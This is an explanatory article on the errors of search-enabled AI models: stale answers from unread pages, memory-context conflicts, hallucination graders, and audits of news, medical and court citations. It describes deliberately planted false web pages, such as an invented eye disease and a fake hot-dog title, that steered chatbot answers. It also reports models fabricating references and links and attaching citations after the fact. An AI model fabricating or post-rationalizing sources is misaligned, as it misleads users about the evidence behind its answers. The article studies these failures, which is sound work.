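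The question repeated the article's story, so any query based on it would have matched the article closely. Few reputable pages discuss such a lurid claim, even to deny it, so the article probably had little competition for a high rank. Demos also found that the foundation had surrounded its pages with technical details that made them more visible. The foundation also looks like a human rights organisation, a type of institution that models tend to favour over individuals.

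The model then repeated the article's claims, so its answer matched its source but was false. Only checking the publisher or searching for independent evidence would have revealed the problem.

Demos tested 50 such claims on five companies' models in English, French and German. Of the answers, 16.6% endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI said it had retired the model, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, whose small model also supported one of the claims, said its raw models lack the reasoning and context scanning built into its finished product. The named models included several small or older ones, so the rates of endorsement and missing disclosure may be lower for current reasoning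 models.

### AI-written references and planted pages

A model may also rely on a page because it looks like a reference work. In tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's AI, on subjects that included the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* notes that the citations appeared on specific, controversial topics. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Faces Questions Over Grokipedia Citations in Responses* reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT draws on a broad mix of public sources and applies safety filters. Grokipedia has over six million articles, many of them presumably on subjects that few other pages cover. If one of these articles contains a hallucination, another company's model can cite it as evidence.

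Researchers and journalists have tested this weakness by planting false pages. In early 2024, the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two research papers about it, one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. By April, Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The short delay suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the pages by searching. Some of the answers went to people who had asked only about discoloured eyelids. A few scientists also cited the papers.

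BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and by the next day several AI tools were repeating the claim. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the test to a change in Google's spam policies, which now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the change to 15 May 2026. Google says the change only clarifies existing rules.

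Both tests used invented subjects that no honest page covered, so they show what happens in a data void, not how easily someone could mislead a chatbot about a well-covered subject. But data voids are common in ordinary use. In November 2026, the firm Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers included a risky site, such as one impersonating a real retailer, compared with 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Results were worst for smaller brands. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it.

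## How models misread the pages they retrieve

A model can repeat an error from a false page, but it can also give a wrong answer when its search returns an accurate one. On HalluHard, nearly all the errors that remained with search were claims that the cited source didn't support. The model may never have opened the right page, or it may have missed the relevant passage, altered a detail, or relied on what it learned in training instead.

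### Answers from search results alone

In a test dated 8 August 2026, researchers at Imperial College London asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, and got 18 results. It opened none of them, answered yes, and cited an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had been CEO since 1 March. Luna's query included "Alex Chriss CEO", which would have favoured pages from Chriss's time in the job.

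*Retrieved but Not Read*, published in October 2026, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training. The facts include 62 additions to drug labels, 52 company figures and stock listings, 47 athletes' transfers and 43 deaths. The rest are changes of senior officers and reclassifications of chemicals. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could tell stale answers from other mistakes. Without search, Luna answered 23% of the open questions correctly, so some of the changes were guessable.

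The researchers first let Luna use OpenAI's own web search. It searched in every run but opened no page in 53.6% of them. They then gave Luna and five open models the same ten saved search results for each fact. They tested one of the open models with reasoning both off and on, which made seven configurations in total. If the correct page wasn't among the top ten results, they added it so that every model could reach it.

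| Model | Opened no page | Right on open questions | Cited page contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, live search | 53.6% | 93.5% | 2.6% |
| Luna, saved results | 9.9% | 91.8% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 64.6% | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 56.5% | 89.6% | 6.4% |
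| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 85.8% | 9.4% |

(The accuracy figures leave out abstentions.)

With the saved results, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were stale, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened a page and cited it. For the open models, the sports figures were 20.2% and 2.1%, although the second represents only one stale answer out of 48.

Part of this gap may have causes other than the lack of reading. Qwen3-8B and the two Gemma configurations produced most of the snippet-only answers, and they were also the least accurate at judging whether a claim was true. Luna's two rows are further evidence, since it opened far fewer pages with live search than with the saved results but was slightly more accurate. OpenAI's tool returned an average of 23 results per search, perhaps with longer extracts, so Luna may have had less need to open pages.

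Whether a snippet is enough depends on the subject. The researchers checked which values appeared in the search engine's snippets.

| Subject | Current value in a snippet | Outdated value in a snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91% | 53% |
| Company figures and listings | 90% | 44% |
| Athletes' clubs | 72% | 70% |
| Senior officers | 69% | 62% |
| Chemical classifications | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 8% | 0% |

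A model that doesn't open the page will rarely see the new clause in a drug label. For athletes, the snippets are about as likely to contain the old club as the new one, and a model that relies on them often has to choose between the two. If it opened the player's Wikipedia page, it would usually find the current club in the first line.

A stale answer often came with a link to a page that could have been used to correct it. When the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

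Models also missed outdated facts that weren't the obvious subject of the question. In one task, the researchers mixed an outdated line with true ones and asked whether the whole list was accurate. The list about the footballer Bernardo Silva included true lines about his French bulldog and his wedding date, but gave his club as Manchester City after he had moved to Real Madrid. GLM-5.3-Flash missed the outdated line in 1.9% of such lists and Qwen3-8B in 33.1%. When the prompt also asked for sources, or asked only for sources, gpt-oss-120b supplied them without flagging the outdated line in 29 of 44 lists.

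These rates may understate the problem in ordinary chats. Most of the prompts required the model to end with a verdict from a fixed list, which usually included "cannot verify". In a separate check without search, adding this requirement made Luna endorse false claims 17.5 percentage points less often. But Luna is a light model, and OpenAI's larger models may read more carefully.

### When the page is in the prompt

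The researchers tested whether access to the page was the problem. They took 50 footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026, stated that each played for their former club, and asked three open models whether this was accurate. The table shows how often each model wrongly agreed. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned an empty reply.

| What the model had | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
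|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma's 14 errors all came in cases where it had opened no page. They disappeared when it had the page, so it could evidently read the page correctly.

Qwen3-8B almost never accepted the old club without evidence, but accepted it about a third of the time after seeing search results. Its errors therefore can't all come from relying on memory over the search results. The snippets themselves probably supplied or confirmed the old club.

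This also complicates the comparison for the other two models. Putting the Wikipedia page in the prompt gave them the right text but also removed nine other results, some of which named the old club. Testing them with the full page and all the snippets would show how much of the improvement came from reading the page.

The text of an opened page may push the question far back in the model's context. The researchers therefore took lists that models had previously got wrong and repeated the whole prompt after each opened page. This corrected 41 of 157 failures (26%), so losing track of the question may explain some of the errors.

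Some questions seem to be harder across models. Where Luna had given a stale answer with live search, 13% of the matching answers in the controlled runs were also stale, compared with 5% where Luna had been correct. Switching models may not be enough to fix these failures.

### What happens inside the model

The researchers examined the same three open models as they processed the retrieved page, to see why a model can have the right page and still give the old answer. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers that represent the text. Normally, only the last layer produces a word. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens convert the numbers at an earlier layer into scores for possible next words, which show roughly which answer the model favours at that point.

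The researchers wrote a short list of facts that placed a player at his old club, then asked for his current club. They ran each prompt with and without the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page and calculated, for each club,

change = score with the page − score without the page

In one example, a list placed the footballer Anthony Gordon at Newcastle United, but his own page listed Barcelona. Adding the page raised Barcelona's logit-lens score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96 in one of the upper layers of Qwen3-8B, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle.

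The page affected models even when they gave the old answer. When Gemma failed, the page raised the new club's score by 5.7 on average, compared with 19.0 when Gemma answered correctly. The larger difference was in the old club's score, which fell by 21.2 when Gemma answered correctly and by 0.5 when it failed. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club was typically ahead when the two clubs first emerged in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end.

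So the models had not simply ignored the page. But the readings don't show that memory overrode it, because the prompt stated the old club. A model that answered "Newcastle" might have been repeating the list rather than recalling its training data.

The readings are also approximate. Near the final layer, the club with the higher score matched the model's answer about 85% of the time, and Gemma's averages for failures come from only nine cases. The score may also change with the answer without causing it. The study didn't test for causation, which would require changing the internal signal for one club and checking whether the answer changed too.

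### Memory against the text

Other experiments deliberately give a model a passage that contradicts what it learned. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages in 2021 and found that models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024, however, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time.

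*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one name swapped may still contain details that fit the original name, while a passage written around the new answer is coherent throughout. The amount of evidence also matters. In a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models given 50 to 100 passages per question fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

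Retrieved text is less likely to correct a model's error when part of the text agrees with what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* calls this confirmation bias and treats it separately from cases with a single source. The athletes' transfers are a natural example, because an athlete's old club could appear in both the snippets and the model's training text.

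*Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse whenever a task required knowledge and the supplied text contradicted what they had learned. The less plausible the text was, the more the models relied on memory. This protects them against absurd pages, but it could also lead them to discount true but surprising news.

Models can also go wrong by following the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions meant to be answered from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted the truth.

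Models have no obvious internal switch between memory and retrieved text. Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another, promote memorised answers while others promote answers from the prompt. But *Memory vs. Context?* cites later work by Li and colleagues in which heads changed roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting a single head therefore may not make a model reliably follow its sources.

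### Finding the passage in a long document

A new warning in a long drug label is harder to find than the first line of a Wikipedia article. Many models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, but Mai and Attia (2025) caution in *HELM Long Context* that they may not use long texts well, since earlier models failed even to pick out one planted sentence.

Reasoning generally seems to help with long documents. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared models with reasoning to related models without it. The table gives their scores on questions about long texts.

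| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (2025 updates) | 77.9 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 80.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 72.1 | 80.8 |

Reasoning did better by about 7 to 10 points in four of the five comparisons. The margins of error range from about 1 to 5 points, so DeepSeek-V3.1's drop of 3.9 points is less certain than the larger gains.

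On conversations with several turns, however, all five reasoning models scored lower, by between 0.4 and 7.1 points. The *FlagEval Findings Report* examined some of the chains of thought and found that the models usually recalled the user's earlier instructions but then failed to follow them in the reply. Evidently, a reasoning model can find the right text and still not use it in its answer.

### Vectara's summarisation test

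The best-known test of faithfulness to a supplied text removes search altogether. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, gives each model an article and asks for a short summary. The prompt forbids the model to infer anything or to use its own knowledge. Vectara's grading model, HHEM, then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

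hallucination rate = summaries scored below 0.5 / articles summarised

Refusals don't count towards the rate, so Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised as well.

Vectara's first leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles with a median length of around 217 words. By late 2025 the top models were hard to tell apart, and Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 private ones, about half of them complex, of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects including law, medicine and finance. In one passage, from a chip manual, one group of pins sets the order in which the device tries its startup modes and another group sets the default width of a data bus. A summary that swapped the two groups would be wrong even if it used only words from the passage.

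Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new articles and were higher for long or complex ones. At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara also listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models with rates above 10%.

This result doesn't show that reasoning caused the errors. The models differ in size, developer and training, and these results don't include a comparison of one model with reasoning on and off. The models may also write summaries of different lengths. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary, and a longer summary is more likely to contain one. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which readers need to compare the rates fairly.

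#### The automatic grader

The results also depend on how well HHEM recognises hallucinations. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, tested an open version of HHEM on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries that a grader catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

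HHEM averaged 65.8%. It scored lowest, 52.6%, on FaithBench, a set of summaries of articles on which automatic graders had often disagreed. HHEM was one of those graders, so the choice of articles put it at a disadvantage. It averaged about 70% on the other three sets. Much larger models were only moderately better graders, and GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%.

Errors of this size matter most when hallucinations are rare. Let h be the true share of bad summaries, s the share of bad ones that the grader catches, and f the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. The published rate is then

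s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A model with a true error rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 4% would appear to have 8%. The second model makes twice as many errors, but its published rate is less than a quarter higher. If the grader also flags one model's writing style more readily, the ranking could reverse.

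Tamber and colleagues proposed a different grader, FaithJudge, which shows a language model other summaries of the same article together with people's notes on their errors. With o3-mini as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. It missed 74 of 396 bad summaries and flagged 27 of 203 good ones. FaithJudge needs people to label several summaries of every article first, so using it on 7,700 articles would be expensive.

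Reasoning models don't consistently hallucinate more than non-reasoning models on FaithJudge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 9.78% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason, had the lowest rates listed, at 6.26% and 6.65%. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had a rate of 12.52%, slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

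These criticisms don't fully apply to the current leaderboard, which uses a commercial version of HHEM that may be more accurate than the open one. Vectara sells that version and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of its announcement. High published rates help Vectara sell these products. This doesn't make the rates wrong, and Vectara's staff helped publish evidence of HHEM's weaknesses, but outsiders can't check the results because the articles are private.

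### Whether reasoning makes models less faithful

The other evidence is also mixed. University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese for factual errors and departures from the supplied context, and GPT-5 with reasoning ranked first. That would be surprising if reasoning generally made models much less faithful to the context, although the ranking also counts factual errors.

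*Retrieved but Not Read* allows a closer comparison because it tests the same model, Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, Gemma was somewhat more likely to open a page, and the share of fact lists in which it missed the stale line fell from 13.0% to 3.7%. Accuracy hardly changed on claims about single facts (77.2% to 77.5%) and fell on open questions (92.0% to 89.6%). The share of answers with a citation that contradicted them rose from 4.9% to 6.4%. Reasoning helped Gemma most when it had to check several statements, and otherwise made little difference or slightly hurt.

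A model's chain of thought can depart from the text even when its answer doesn't. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it, then had a larger model check the answer and every sentence of the reasoning. On questions about news articles, 67.4% of the answers from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights were faithful to the article, but every sentence was faithful in only 6.0% of its chains of thought. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 92.0% and 28.4%.

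The 6.0% sounds worse than it is because one unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. A chain of thirty sentences would pass only about 6% of the time even if each sentence had a 91% chance of being faithful. Some of the failed sentences also had little to do with the answer. When Nie and colleagues kept only the steps that mattered most to the answer, 39.1% of the DeepSeek model's chains and 52.9% of Qwen's had no unfaithful sentences. Both figures are still well below those for the answers. Model size also mattered. Averaged over five sets of questions, the 1.5-billion-weight model's answers were faithful 20 percentage points less often than those of the 7-billion-weight model in the same family.

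A misreading that doesn't affect one answer may affect the next. For cases in which a model had answered correctly despite an unfaithful step, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the point the model had misread, and kept the one that caused the most errors. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions and Qwen to 48.8%. Selecting the questions this way inflates the rates, but a user who asks a follow-up question about the same article could run into the same misreading by accident.

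## Misattributed and fabricated citations

People checking a search-enabled answer usually start with its citations, which can go wrong in four ways. The cited work may not exist. The link may be dead or lead to a different page. The work may exist but not support the claim. Or the model may have generated its answer first and then attached a source that seemed to fit. On HalluHard, search removed most references to missing or misdescribed sources but left many claims that the cited source didn't support.

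### Testing a citation

To find out whether a cited work exists, a checker looks up its title in bibliographic databases and, if that fails, in the archive of the journal named in the reference. Reading the reference alone isn't enough, because models build invented references out of real parts. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines a reference to a nonexistent 2022 review article on single-session treatments for mental health. The listed first author does research on such treatments, and the listed co-authors have published with that author. The volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, starts the way the journal's other DOIs do.

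Links are easier to test automatically. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a program to request each address and record whether it got an error. The program then searched for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed and the link was out of date. The researchers counted dead links with no archived copy as invented.

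A working link can lead to the wrong source. In *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on a urological condition, two reviewers opened every citation and sorted it by whether the source was real and whether it contained the cited information. They needed a category for links to a source that contained the information but was not the one named.

Testing whether a source supports a claim takes more work, because a person or another model has to read the source and compare the two. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the decision at hand. For example, a trial in young adults might support a sentence about a drug's side effects but be a poor guide for an 80-year-old deciding whether to take it.

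None of these checks can detect a citation that the model added after writing a claim, because the source may be real, the link may work and the page may support the claim.

### Where the answer came from

A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that says the same. The citation is correct even though the page did not affect the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Ordinary citation checks do not test for that causal effect.

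If a cited page confirms that Berlin is Germany's capital, a reader who only wants that fact is well served even if the model didn't use the page to answer. Whether the model used the page matters when the page and the model's memory disagree. A model that relies on the page will change its answer when the page changes, but one that adds citations after answering may keep its old answer and cite the updated page for it. This is one possible explanation for outdated answers that link to pages contradicting them.

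Because you can't tell from an answer what caused it, Wallat and colleagues changed the input and checked how the citations changed. They used Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, and gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then copied a few words that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked again. The copied words don't support any claim on their own, so adding them shouldn't make the model cite that passage.

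When its answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, which overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage with a planted phrase, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized could be quite different.

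Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a comparison that the original lacked:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

The comparison matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. All of the answers had cited such a passage before any words were planted, so it isn't alarming that 79% to 90% cited it somewhere afterward. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, planting four words led the model to cite the passage for the statement in about 13% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions. These rates are lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57% partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, whether or not it repeated the planted words,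 and the models also differ.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

This is good evidence that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It's weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because a model could take the answer from the right passage and then cite the wrong one because of matching words. The planted words might also count as slight evidence, since the plot summary was about the Joker.

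Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Like o3, these agents learn to reason between searches, but they are smaller. Their rates stayed within about four points of the original model's on all four sets of questions, and one agent, R-Search, was slightly worse on every set. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about seven points, and Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searching so that every model saw the same passages. Within those limits, rewarding correct answers didn't improve the agents' citations, as one might expect, since the reward ignored citations.

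### References written from memory

Models invent the most references when they have no access to a search engine or database. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a literature-review system of the same name that draws on 45 million scientific papers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes the team's finding that other models produced plausible reference lists in which 78% to 98% of the titles were fabricated, with the worst rates in biomedicine. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) gives a range of 78% to 90% for GPT-4o and puts OpenScholar's citation accuracy close to that of human experts.

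Most of the real papers that the other models cited didn't support the claims they were cited for either. But the researchers checked the claims against abstracts, so they would have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

Akari Asai, who led the OpenScholar work, later tested GPT-5 for Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025). Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o, according to Nature. This implies a rate of about 78% for GPT-4o, at the bottom of the range in the OpenScholar study. The 39% includes muddled references to real papers, so the share of invented works must be lower.

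With web access, GPT-5 earned a correctness score of 55% on open-ended computer science questions, compared with 54% for human experts and 57% for a version of OpenScholar. The score depends partly on how well citations support the statements, but it isn't a citation error rate. HalluHard is better evidence of how search affects references because it tested the same models with and without search.

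The offline fabrication rate varies widely, even for one model. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors, often in the DOI. In the OpenScholar study, 78% or more were fabricated. Some of the difference is probably because a general review can cite famous papers, whereas a narrow question may call for obscure ones.

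### Links from models that can search

Rao and colleagues checked links that ten products with web search gave in their answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Two of the products were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. The table shows five of the ten products.

| Product | Links checked | Not working | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
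| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

It is surprising that a model with search would invent a link, since it could copy the address from its results. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents blend patterns from several addresses while writing a long report. Some models may also write links without searching. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o search preview, had an archived copy. If the links had come from a real but outdated index, at least a few would have had one.

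Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models (10.7% versus 4.8%). That conclusion depends on Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average search model. The results also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, differs from GPT-4o, which isn't one, in many other ways.

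The shares of citations counted as invented may also be somewhat too high, although Rao and colleagues call them conservative. A real page that the Wayback Machine never saved would count as invented once it went offline.

Dead links are the easiest of these faults to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tested links and let them replace the bad ones. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their breakdown of GPT-5.1's final links lists 1.8% as probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6% figure, so the improvement may be a little smaller than stated. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. A link checker also doesn't check a page's content, so it would pass a working link to an unrelated page.

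### The Tow Center's test of news excerpts

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to its source. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL, then checked by hand whether it had the right article, publisher and URL.

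All eight tools had live search. They included ChatGPT Search, DeepSeek Search, Gemini and two versions each of Perplexity and Grok. The test compared products, so it can't show whether reasoning made a difference.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, including some for articles it had correctly identified. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies, and it never declined to answer.

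The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more correct answers and more wrong answers than the free versions, because they declined to answer less often. o3 had done the same on PersonQA compared with o1.

Some links led to a republished copy of the article instead of the original. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a USA Today article, for instance, although USA Today blocks the crawler that collects web pages for ChatGPT. A reader would still find the text there, but USA Today would lose the visit. Licensing deals didn't guarantee better results. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner has a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper.

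The task was unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. The researchers also chose excerpts that Google could find within its first three results, so ordinary search was guaranteed to do well. Still, a tool that failed to find the article could have reported that, but all except Microsoft's Copilot were more likely to give a wrong answer.

### Audits of answers about the news

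The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested more typical questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

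Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) breaks the results down by assistant.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems. Without it, the other three assistants would average 18%, assuming that each answered about the same number of questions. The sourcing category also includes answers that cite nothing, and the EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists faults ranging from invented links to crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. The 31% rate of sourcing problems therefore can't be read as a rate of fabricated citations. All four assistants can search the web, but the results are for whole products and don't separate out reasoning models.

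In an earlier BBC round, described in The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 journalists assessed answers to 100 questions in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The later figure is lower, but the second round added many countries and languages, so the two figures don't measure a trend. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

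In another large news audit in 2026, Forum AI collected 12,542 expert-judged answers from four chatbots. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw, but that figure also counts partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled media, not just factual errors. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited such media. Such a citation can be accurate, and may even be the right one for a question about a government's official position.

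Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. This may be partly because such answers tend to be longer and make more claims.

A citation can support an answer and still be the wrong source for the question. Stanford HAI's account of 12,600 answers from six chatbots describes a question based on a BBC Hindi report that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%, so someone checking the answer against its source would have accepted it.

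For a benchmark, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff hand-marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which covered subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five marking criteria included whether the chatbot cited good sources. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and none repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive civic questions, but the models were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources. Several also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A citation could easily hide that mistake, since an official page about England would support the rule without showing that Scotland has a different one. The overall findings don't separate models by whether they searched or reasoned.

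### Medical answers

In news audits, people mostly judge whole answers, while SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers, compared individual statements with their cited sources. The main finding of *When fluency outpaces provenance* was that valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model used retrieval. This finding fits HalluHard's results on medical guidelines, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning models from others.

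Requiring sources to support every claim in an answer is strict, but it can be appropriate in medicine. If an answer gives the correct dose from its source but adds an unsupported remark about combining the drug with another, that remark may be what harms the patient.

### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court punished a New York lawyer for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at about 712 in December 2025, with some 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. The database grew by about five entries a day between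 those dates.

The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Growth in the total could partly reflect more vigilant judges and older decisions that Charlotin added later.

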